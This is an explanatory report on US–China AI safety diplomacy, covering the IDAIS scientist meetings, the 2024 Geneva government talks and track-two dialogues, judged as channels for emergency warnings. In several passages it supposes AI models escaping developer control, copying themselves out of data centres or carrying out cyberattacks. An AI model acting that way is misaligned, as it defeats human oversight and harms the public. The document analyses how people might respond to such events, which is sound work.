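In London the scientists warned that within a year, individuals, criminal groups and other non-state actors with very limited means would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed. They mentioned attacks on hospitals, water supplies, power grids, financial markets and air traffic control, and judged that some damage was already likely because preparations had started too late. They added that the misuse of AI in biology was following the same path more slowly. The full text appears in both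 languages in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave a similar warning, with a similarly short timetable, according to The Next Web's *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*.

Most of the London recommendations are meant to prevent attacks or limit their damage. The signatories said that governments should strengthen critical systems and test frontier models before release, and that developers should let trusted defenders use a dangerous model first so that they can repair the flaws it finds. They also wanted legally binding thresholds that would delay the release of a model with advanced hacking skills. Such a delay matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the weights once they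 are released.

One recommendation that would help once an attack had begun was for governments and industry to share threat indicators, the technical traces by which defenders recognise an attack. The signatories called arrangements between the leading AI countries "essential" and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

In the earlier example, officials in Beijing trace a cyberattack to an American model. If Chinese and American defenders already exchanged traces of such attacks, they might discover within hours that the same tools had hit power companies in both countries, which would make a criminal gang a more likely culprit than the US government. Without the exchange, a scientist in California could tell a friend at Tsinghua that American power companies were under attack too. That would be useful, but the friend would have no quick way to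 check it.

### Company meetings in Geneva, 2023

Another set of unofficial talks involved more of the companies that build frontier models. In July and October 2023, scientists and policy experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva. These meetings were separate from IDAIS and from the government talks in Geneva in May 2024.

The Financial Times revealed the meetings in January 2024, and other outlets' accounts are based on its report. Its sources were mostly unnamed participants, although Salman Shaikh, whose mediation group convened the meetings, spoke on the record. Shaikh said the meetings were meant to draw attention to the risks and opportunities of widely used AI models, according to Cohen (2024), *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy*. The organisers had told American, British and Chinese officials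 about the meetings in advance, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*.

Company staff are likely to be the first to notice that a model is misbehaving or that someone has stolen its weights. Only the American side sent companies to Geneva. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, and that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu took no part. An OpenAI engineer who made friends in Geneva could warn a Chinese professor about an American model, but ByteDance's staff would have no contacts from the meeting to warn if one of their own models went wrong.

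### Whom the scientists could call

IDAIS partly makes up for this. Its *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four IDAIS statements, who include the chief executive and the chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research and a co-founder of the Chinese start-up StepFun. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai, and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, signed in Shanghai. But nobody on the four lists gives a current post at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba, so anyone using IDAIS contacts to pass on a warning about one of those companies' models would first need an introduction to someone there.

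The scientists have different contacts from the former officials in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. Kahl would know which Pentagon office handles a crisis. Neither Yao nor Bengio has run a defence ministry, but either could judge an engineer's account of what the model was doing and would probably find the right engineer faster than Kahl.

The Chinese scientists seem closer to their government than the Western scientists are to Washington. Some work at state-funded institutions that advise the government. Two signatories of the Shanghai statement came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which Concordia AI describes as important in testing AI systems, advising on policy and setting standards. In July 2025 Hinton and Yao also met Chen Jining, the Communist Party chief of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials.

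*International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' account of the first four meetings, describes briefings for senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai. It describes no comparable briefing for senior American officials, though unnamed policymakers joined the scientists in Venice. American scientists may well talk to officials privately. But the public record shows a clearer way for a warning from an American laboratory to reach the Chinese leadership than for a Chinese warning to reach the White House.

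Fu could help to connect the two networks. She signed the statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai, and she knows the American former officials from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. If a Chinese scientist came to her with a warning, she could pass it to someone with experience of the Pentagon. But the connection would then depend on her alone, and she might be unreachable in an emergency, for example during a flight.

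Bengio has a wider network through the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science of AI risk that he chairs. Countries at the Bletchley Park summit commissioned the series. For the 2026 edition, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The panel gives Bengio contacts whom governments chose, but their job is to advise on a scientific report, and a member who received an urgent warning would have no special authority to pass it on.

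The report could still make a warning easier to believe, because people in both countries can cite the same evidence. Concordia AI describes a 2026 commentary that cited the report, with Anthropic's Mythos model as an example, to argue that AI had become a global problem and that only China and the United States could lead the world in managing it. An official who accepted that argument would at least already believe that a model could do serious harm.

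### The comparison with Pugwash

Supporters of IDAIS compare it with the Pugwash conferences of the Cold War. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. About thirty met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia. Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The scientists in Beijing made a similar comparison when they wrote that scientific and governmental coordination had helped avert nuclear catastrophe.

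The AI meetings resemble the Pugwash conferences in that both brought together eminent scientists who understood a dangerous technology firsthand and did not speak for their governments. However, Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, so he has an interest in the comparison. It is also hard to know how much credit Pugwash deserves for treaties that governments negotiated, or whether track-two talks put AI on the agenda of the 2023 summit.

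Even if Gardels is right about all the treaties, the earliest, the Partial Test Ban Treaty, came in 1963, six years after the first conference. That kind of influence is valuable, and IDAIS may come to have it. But the treaties are a precedent for persuading governments over several years, and an AI emergency would leave hours or days to act.

Governments controlled nuclear weapons, so a scientist who persuaded a government had persuaded the people in charge of them, but private companies build most frontier AI models. Gardels sees this as a reason to listen to disinterested scientists, who do not profit from building the technology quickly. Their independence is a strength when they issue statements, but it could be a handicap in an emergency, because a professor with no ties to the company involved would be among the last to hear about the problem. The participants from Zhipu, ByteDance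 and Anthropic are less disinterested but would be better placed to give an early warning.

### What exists between the meetings

The Safe AI Forum began in 2023 as a project of FAR AI and is now an independent nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies. The Packard Foundation gave $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and another $150,000 in 2026, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The organisation also runs workshops and researches possible agreements between the United States and China. Contact continues between meetings. In March 2026, for example, Heide led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua.

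Some of the ideas have also spread beyond the meetings. The World Economic Forum (2025) referred to the Beijing statement in its proposal for red lines on AI behaviour. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers such as cyberattacks, deception and self-replication, and a companion report tested 18 large models against them. This work closely resembles what the scientists had asked for in Beijing and Venice, but Concordia AI links it to ideas that Zhou had presented in 2024, so IDAIS cannot claim it as its own result.

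Participants have also had time to get to know each other. Seven people signed all of the first four statements: the four founders, plus Hadfield, Heide and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR AI. Of the seven, only Yao and Zhang work in China. If either told Bengio that something had gone badly wrong, Bengio would be hearing it from someone he had worked with since 2023. Few Chinese and American officials have worked with their counterparts for that long.

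In an emergency, the participants would also need to know how to reach each other quickly. There is no public evidence that IDAIS keeps a contact list, holds regular calls between meetings or has ever rehearsed an emergency. A list could exist in private, since publishing emergency phone numbers would be unwise. Regular calls and exercises involving dozens of people from several countries would be harder to keep private, and the organisers would have reason to mention them to donors and governments.

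The nearest thing on the public record is a workshop, "Early Warning and Crisis Coordination for Advanced AI", held beside Shanghai's annual AI conference in July 2025. It was not an IDAIS event, but it involved some of the same people and institutions. The hosts included Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua CISS, the Tsinghua institute that Xue directs and the Oxford initiative that later co-hosted the London meeting. Participants met under the Chatham House rule, which lets them report what was said but not who said it. Concordia AI has not reported whether they practised a response or agreed on whom to call.

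IDAIS meetings have been about five to ten months apart, so an emergency would almost certainly occur between meetings. A scientist with a warning would then have to call a colleague's private phone number, and the colleague, twelve or more time zones away, might not answer.

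## The government talks in Geneva, May 2024

The only official US–China talks on AI during Joe Biden's presidency took place in a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024 and lasted seven hours. They grew out of Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) contains one sentence on AI, in which the two leaders affirm the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through talks between their governments.

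Nobody announced who would attend these talks or how often they would take place. The Carnegie Endowment called the agreement modest and found the Chinese statement even vaguer than the American one. Caixin Global's *Xi-Biden Meeting Yields Pledge for Better Military Communications, Anti-Drug Cooperation* (2023) reported that the presidents had agreed to establish a dialogue "mechanism", a word that suggests regular meetings.

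Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, had seemed to want what the Los Angeles Times later called "a red phone for AI", in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The White House mentioned no emergency line in 2023. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Xi and Wang believed the two countries had to cooperate on AI, but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process. Wang and Secretary of State Antony Blinken did not agree to hold the talks until April 2024, according to Martina and Hunnicutt in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

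### Two agendas

A few days before the meeting, American officials told reporters they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced AI. They did not plan a joint statement or research, and American "technology protection policies", which include limits on advanced chip sales to China, were not up for negotiation. One official said it was worth "opening a channel for communication", as Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) reported. In context, that meant continuing talks about risks, not an emergency line.

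China's announcement before the talks listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern" (Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024)). The last item left room to discuss export controls, which the Americans had just ruled out as a topic.

The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials came from each side. The two governments named the leaders and the agencies but not the other participants.

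| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Other agencies | Commerce Department | Science ministry, industry ministry, CAC, economic planning commission, Communist Party foreign affairs office |
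| Wanted to discuss | Technical risks of advanced systems | Export controls, AI for development, a leading role for the United Nations |
| Complained about | China's misuse of AI | US restrictions on China's AI industry |

Many American accounts describe this as a mismatch between experts and diplomats. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) says that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) gives much the same explanation.

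The lists of agencies only partly fit this account. China sent people from its science and industry ministries and from the CAC, which regulates AI. Chhabra and Center worked on technology, but as security and foreign-policy officials. Without the other delegates' names, it is impossible to know how many people on either side could have explained how a model might copy itself out of a data centre.

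The difference in leadership is clearer. Yang's department manages relations with the United States, whereas the ministry's arms control department usually negotiates on global AI governance. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, concluded soon after the meeting that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of its relationship with Washington, much as it saw climate talks, while the Americans saw them as a specialist discussion of safety.

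### What happened in the room

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese officials treated runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and quickly turned the discussion to export controls. They also proposed joint research projects, according to China-US Focus, although the Americans had ruled these out in advance.

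Sullivan thinks the Chinese doubts were largely sincere. China was focused on using AI across its economy, so American fears about extreme risks seemed abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, is more suspicious. He doubts that China was ever uninterested in artificial general intelligence or unaware of its dangers, and says it fell behind because it lacked computing power, not because it chose to.

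This disagreement matters for emergencies. If Sullivan is right, an official in Beijing who received a warning about loss of control in 2024 might not have believed it was possible, but if Remler is right, the same official might have taken the idea seriously in private while dismissing it in negotiations. An unofficial contact could help show which of them is right, because a Chinese scientist can tell an American colleague what officials in Beijing think without weakening China's bargaining position.

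The next day, the two governments published separate accounts. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and recorded American concern about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese account, in CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), called the talks "in-depth, professional and constructive" and recorded China's objection to American "restrictions and repression". Both governments said they had discussed the risks of AI and how to manage them.

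Only the American account mentions keeping lines of communication open, and it attributes this view only to the United States. According to the Chinese account, both sides recommitted to what the presidents agreed at Woodside. Neither government announced a date for another meeting or named anyone to contact between meetings.

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the meeting produced no significant results but writes that the two sides identified critical risks that needed more work. According to The Japan Times, both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. Geopolitechs called the meeting "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but considered it a success that the two sides could discuss AI calmly at such a tense time.

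### Why no second round followed

When Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). Sullivan was slightly more cautious in public and spoke of "work towards another round" (White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024)). No second round took place under Biden.

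Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' 2026 podcast from Geneva, he called the official talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said that each side had arrived with its own idea of the agenda. Hass had already left government by 2024, so his judgement is probably secondhand. China-US Focus wrote at the time that the meeting followed months of preparation. Both accounts could be true if officials spent those months deciding whether and when to meet. The two published agendas support Hass's main point.

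But better preparation could not have removed the disagreement over export controls. Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024) reports that the United States had tightened its rules on chip sales several times in the 18 months before Geneva. The United States wanted to discuss the dangers of advanced AI with China while making it harder for China to build it. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability as a "trap". Careful planning might have revealed this problem earlier, and the meeting might then not have happened.

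Chinese experts had another reason to doubt the American agenda. The Geopolitechs analysis was written by a participant in several unofficial discussions that spring. In them, the Americans kept asking whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, while many of the Chinese experts asked about their country's right to develop AI. Some of the Chinese experts thought China was already ahead on regulation and that the Americans were the ones who needed to show they were serious. Chinese companies had to check the legality of their training data and submit to safety evaluations, while the United States relied mostly on voluntary promises from its companies.

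Xiao Qian of Tsinghua also argues that the main obstacles to official talks are "less technical than political" (Xiao 2026, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, published in English by *Foreign Policy*). Experts were already discussing many of the technical questions in IDAIS and in track two talks. Xiao advises governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but she also faults Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda for the talks planned in 2026.

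The American election was another possible reason for the delay. In May 2024 RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, published a commentary warning that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan says he urged the incoming team to continue them and found little interest, and official contact on AI lapsed in 2025. The change of president can explain the delay in the eight months between Geneva and Biden's departure only if Chinese officials were waiting to see who won, which they may have been. Sullivan said after the August meetings that they regarded elections and transitions as sensitive periods, and "an appropriate time" could easily have meant after the vote.

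Most likely, the dispute over export controls gave neither government much reason to resume the talks quickly in 2024, and the change of administration then extended the delay from months to two years.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also said their countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner".

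The United States had already pledged in 2022 to keep humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but China had not. Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI, called such a pledge "a low bar to clear" on the day of the Geneva talks (Keaten (2024), in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*). Sullivan writes that agreement still took more than a year of negotiation. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so agreeing would separate China from Moscow.

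If the negotiation over the statement lasted more than a year, it began before Woodside, and the Geneva delegations can at most have helped it along. Some accounts still describe the statement as a product of the May talks, including *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had reached the same principle seven months before the presidents. This shows that unofficial talks can identify a point both governments will later accept, but not that the talks caused the agreement. The principle was already American policy, so any influence would have been on Beijing, and nobody has described how the teams' conclusion reached Xi or whether it changed his mind. The presidents' general language about prudence was also much weaker than the teams' rules for AI-enabled weapons.

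MacCarthy and Schonander describe the nuclear statement as a parallel declaration. Each government thought the rule wise for its own reasons and would have followed it whatever the other did, so they negotiated only when and how to announce it. They could therefore make the statement without trusting each other, and neither had to inspect, notify or telephone the other.

An AI system in one country's early-warning network could mistake a satellite launch for a missile attack. An officer would pass the alarm to the president, who would decide what to do. A human would control the decision, as Biden and Xi promised, but would be acting on false information. It would help to call the other capital and ask what it had launched, but their statement includes no arrangement for that call.

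Sun Chenghao, who works with Xiao at Tsinghua, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026), he proposes that, as a further step, the two countries break nuclear weapons systems and conflict scenarios into stages and look for the risks at each one. This work would show where a false alarm could arise, but the governments would still have to agree on whom to call about it.

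### One meeting and no telephone number

Biden and Xi also agreed at Woodside to restore military contacts and to work together against fentanyl. As a result, the top generals spoke in December 2023, defence officials met in January 2024, and a working group addressed drug issues. At the Lima summit, the two presidents welcomed a year of renewed military talks, including exchanges between regional commanders. So the political climate of 2024 did not prevent officials from meeting more than once.

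Repeated contact makes it easier to call in a crisis. Officials who speak every few months learn which office answers, who can interpret and how long a reply takes. They can also discover that a number is wrong before an emergency. After Geneva, neither delegation had a routine reason to call the other, so nobody could find out in advance whether a crisis call would work. At Lima, the presidents urged continued use of "diplomatic, military, law enforcement, commercial, and financial channels", a list that did not include AI.

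Even so, each side learned from this one meeting whom the other would send. If an American model had attacked Chinese power stations in June 2024, Yang would have known that Chhabra handled technology at the White House. The Americans had met people from the CAC and the industry ministry, agencies that might have to order a Chinese company to act. Yang and Chhabra had spent seven hours in the same room, so a call between them would have been easier than one between strangers. Both would also have spoken for their governments, which professors in unofficial dialogues cannot do.

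This advantage was limited. Yang could probably have brought a message from Washington to senior diplomats, but as head of the America department he had no power to shut down a model. Officials below him in the delegation came closer to having that power, but nothing published suggests that they exchanged phone numbers with the Americans or agreed when to use them. In a serious emergency that autumn, Sullivan would more likely have called Wang, whom he had met several times since May 2023. Wang could have reached Xi, but both would have needed engineers to tell them what had gone wrong.

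These contacts also didn't last long on the American side. Biden's team left office in January 2025, and a Chinese official who called its members after that would have reached private citizens. Former officials such as Remler could still pass on a warning, but they could no longer speak for the United States. Sullivan considers track two talks valuable but "no substitute" for talks between governments.

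In August 2026, Xiao was still proposing that the relevant agencies designate emergency contact points for AI. She presented this as a modest first step, easier than setting up a full crisis mechanism. Despite their disagreement about chips, the delegations in Geneva could have done it in an afternoon by exchanging names and telephone numbers.

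## Unofficial talks without government talks, 2025 to early 2026

Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the AI dialogue with China, but failed to persuade them. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, he recalls that their view was "far more laissez-faire". This is only Sullivan's side of the story, and he wanted his own project to continue, but his account is consistent with the administration's first year.

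Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. In February the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint declaration at the AI summit in Paris. In June the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute CAISI, dropping the word "safety". In July the administration used its AI Action Plan to tell agencies to promote American AI abroad and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Yaqi Li sets out these steps in the China Focus essay and concludes that Washington had moved from managing shared risks to competing.

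In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. At the same session, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called for a global consensus on AI governance (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*).

American officials could still have talked to Beijing about accidents, since a government can reject global governance of AI and still want to know that a Chinese model has escaped its developer's control. But none of this gave them much reason to start such a conversation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* suggested that the US–China government dialogue might have stalled, and that China's new formal talks with Britain could help keep communication open with a major Western country. In an emergency, the British government would have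 had to understand any message sent through London and pass it on.

### Busan and Beijing, October 2025

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, for the first time in Trump's second term. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi saw good potential for cooperation on AI, which he mentioned alongside illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. Concordia AI noted that the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presents the meeting as a trade deal and begins with fentanyl ingredients, rare earths and semiconductors.

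During the same week, former officials, scholars and business people from both countries met in Beijing for the eighth round of a track-two dialogue on the digital economy. The leader of the American group was Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who commanded US forces in the Pacific when the spy plane and the Chinese fighter collided in 2001. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) calls official contact on these subjects "inadequate, inconsistent, and politically constrained" and describes track two as "often serving as the only functioning venue for substantive exchange".

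People who attend track-two meetings have an interest in calling them useful, but these participants' recommendations suggest that, after eight rounds, they did not think their own meetings were enough. They asked for contact points that would survive changes of government. They also proposed a high-level dialogue on loss of control, which would include leading AI laboratories and safety experts and continue through political disputes. None of the eight Americans worked for a company that builds frontier models.

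The delegates also identified a translation problem that could waste time in an emergency. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". If a Chinese engineer reported an *anquan* incident at a laboratory, an American might not know whether someone had broken into the computers or the model itself had done something dangerous.

### Go-betweens and a Chinese counterpart

Concordia AI, which reports on these meetings, is a social enterprise in Beijing founded by Brian Tse, a former affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. It has also published research with the Carnegie Endowment and briefed Google DeepMind, Brookings and the Frontier Model Forum on AI safety in China. It hosted a forum on AI safety at Shanghai's annual AI conference, which Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* describes as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. Since IDAIS contacts may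 not reach Google DeepMind directly, a Chinese scientist with a warning for that company might do better to contact Tse's staff first.

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment convenes track-two dialogues between American and Chinese AI experts, including one in Singapore in April 2026. He also studies the institutions his Chinese guests come from. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched on the sidelines of the Paris summit. The association's main job is to represent China in international AI discussions. Unlike CAISI, it does not test models itself, though several of its member institutions do.

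The association lists a telephone number at Tsinghua University that an American looking for a Chinese counterpart could have called, but it is less clear who would have answered. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* described the association as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. The people behind it are well connected. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan are prominent members, and Fu Ying announced the launch in a newspaper article, although the association's website does not mention her. An American who already knew one of them would probably do better to call that person directly.

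The association also has some influence in industry. In July 2025 Chinese AI companies renewed a set of safety commitments under its name, but DeepSeek was missing from the new round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Singer and colleagues expected the association to have difficulty working with the United States because of uncertainty about CAISI's future, the administration's preference for talking about AI's opportunities, and hawkish attitudes in both countries.

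Meanwhile, China was developing emergency procedures at home. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body, TC260, issued guidelines for companies that provide AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks, and grade them on four levels of severity. Companies are to prepare response teams, hold drills and report significant incidents to regulators. Concordia AI notes that the guidelines do not mention loss of control, but thinks the same procedures could eventually cover it. The procedures might help Chinese regulators learn of a serious incident quickly. The regulators would then have to decide whether to tell the Americans, and in 2025 the two governments had no AI dialogue in which to do so.

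### Other meetings, and how many there are

In April 2025 Singapore's government hosted a conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for AI safety with 88 signatories from 11 countries. According to Li's essay, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai on 10 March 2026 to compare the two countries' rules for frontier AI and discuss international coordination. The workshop was probably part of the same trip as Fynn Heide's visit to Tsinghua that month.

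The Asia Society, an American nonprofit, takes part in a track 1.5 dialogue on politics, trade and technology that began in 2023. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) reports that its third meeting, in Beijing on 25 August 2026, had AI on the agenda. Representatives of Chinese government agencies attended, so a warning raised there would reach the Chinese state directly. But MLex's summary mentions no serving American officials, and three meetings in about three years leave long gaps.

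It is hard to say how much the whole network grew. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted eight AI-focused dialogues between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of them mainly about frontier AI safety. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (September 2026) cited a Concordia AI count of twelve. The later count is 50% higher after a little over two years, but the two may cover different things. The first includes track 1.5 dialogues, while Kimmel calls all twelve "Track IIs". Kimmel also doesn't say what period the twelve cover or whether they include dialogues that have stopped meeting.

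Twelve active dialogues would provide fewer than twelve separate channels for a warning, because the same people attend several of them. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua belongs to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, attended the October 2025 talks in Beijing, and is vice dean of the institute that Xue directs. That institute launched the association with Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. On the American side, Karson Elmgren co-wrote both the IAPS proposal for an incident channel and the Carnegie study of the association, and went to China in spring 2026 to discuss loss of control. This overlap could help a warning travel faster, since everyone can reach everyone else in one or two calls. But if Xiao were ill or under orders not to talk to foreigners, several dialogues would lose a contact at once.

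### Why the meetings went on

Li argues that the two countries stopped cooperating on AI policy after January 2025 while their researchers cooperated more. Research cooperation needs no diplomatic agreement, government budget or political sponsor. Private foundations can pay for it, universities can host it, and a glossary or a paper keeps its value when relations get worse. Cooperation on climate change, by contrast, depended on support from leaders and their envoys, and Li says it shrank sharply when Trump withdrew that support in his first term.

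Li adds three features of AI that make this cooperation last:

- The technical risks are shared, since a faulty system built in San Francisco can also harm people in Shanghai.
- There is no mature international body to assess those risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate, so researchers fill the gap.
- People who once worked together, for example at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, now work at universities, companies and institutes in several countries, and would stay in touch if any single dialogue closed.

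The last of these matters most for an emergency, because friends can contact each other outside meetings. If a dialogue lost its funding, Tse could still telephone a former Oxford colleague. The argument about a missing scientific body was already getting weaker when Li wrote. Bengio's International AI Safety Report does part of the work such a body would do, and the United Nations had set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025.

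The claim about independence from government also fits the American side better than the Chinese. The Berggruen Institute can fund a meeting even if the White House disapproves. But Tsinghua is a state university, and Singer and colleagues note that Chinese university presidents are generally party officials. American participants also depend on governments, at least for visas. The delegates in Beijing asked Washington to make it easier for Chinese AI and semiconductor scholars to attend conferences.

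The meetings probably also survived because neither government wanted to stop them. Brookings says that even in tense periods both governments recognised that AI could increase the risk of unintended escalation, which gave them a reason to keep communicating. In 2025 China was openly asking for cooperation on AI, and the Trump administration seems to have had no interest in official talks but not to have opposed unofficial ones. Private funding would protect the meetings if a government were indifferent, but it would help much less if Beijing told its scholars not to attend.

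### Separate circles in Washington, close ties in Beijing

Li concedes that this research rarely reaches policymakers, for different reasons in each country. In the United States, foundations that care about AI safety pay for the dialogues. The research that shapes congressional hearings and White House strategy comes mostly from think tanks concerned with security and competition, many of which depend on government contracts and donors close to the defence industry. The two groups share some people but otherwise have little contact.

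Li offers no figures for this, and some participants do have security experience: Blair was a senior military commander, and Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon. But other evidence is consistent with Li's argument. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Ryan Hass says he has heard scepticism about track two both in government and since leaving it. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on AI governance. Many of them saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

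This would matter greatly if a Chinese scientist called an American colleague about a model that was copying itself. The colleague might fully believe the scientist and still not know which official to call. An official who had never met the colleague and thought such dialogues naive might then suspect that Beijing was using a well-meaning academic to slow American companies down.

Li writes that the institutions in China are closer to the state. That gives their researchers more influence at home but makes it harder for foreigners to know whether they are hearing independent analysis or the government's message. For example, the association includes the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and another institute under the industry ministry.

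This doubt is a clear drawback for joint research, but its effect in an emergency is more mixed. An American who wanted Beijing to act would prefer a contact with good access to a ministry. If a Chinese scholar called to say that a cyberattack was an accident, the call would be more useful if the government had asked the scholar to make it. The American would need to know whether it had, and could be sure only if the two sides had agreed in advance on a way to mark official messages.

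Li's proposed remedies include regular briefings for policymakers, liaisons between the dialogues and the two countries' standards bodies, and government jobs for dialogue participants. The jobs would help most in an emergency, because they would put someone who knew the Chinese participants inside the government. But Li's example comes from Britain, where Jade Leung worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and then OpenAI before becoming chief technology officer of the country's AI Safety Institute.

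### From regular meetings to an urgent call

The meetings continued in 2025 despite a quarrel over tariffs and chips, which shows that participants valued the contact and funders kept paying for it. Some supporters might conclude that the dialogues would also work in an emergency, but surviving a political quarrel is only one of the seven tests for an emergency channel.

But the quarrel of 2025 was not about harm caused by an AI system. If Chinese investigators traced an attack on their power stations to an American model, AI would be the subject of the quarrel, and a Chinese professor who discussed it privately with an American might be accused of leaking secrets. Discussing research priorities in Singapore carried no such risk. The evidence is also skewed toward dialogues that lasted, because people write about those and no public list shows how many others quietly stopped.

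A year of successful workshops does not show whether unofficial dialogues would work in an emergency. The strongest reason for doubt is the Defense Telephone Link. It worked in test calls, but Beijing declined a US call on it during the 2023 balloon incident. The test calls had shown that the line was connected, but not how Beijing would respond when it was angry.

Scientists may be freer to answer than generals, whose words commit their country. But unofficial talks would still have to pass the other six tests, and the meetings of 2025 provide little evidence on whether they would. No published account from that year describes a participant passing on an urgent message or states how long a reply took. And because the two governments were holding no AI talks, an American scientist with a warning from Beijing could not simply pass it to the official in charge of them.

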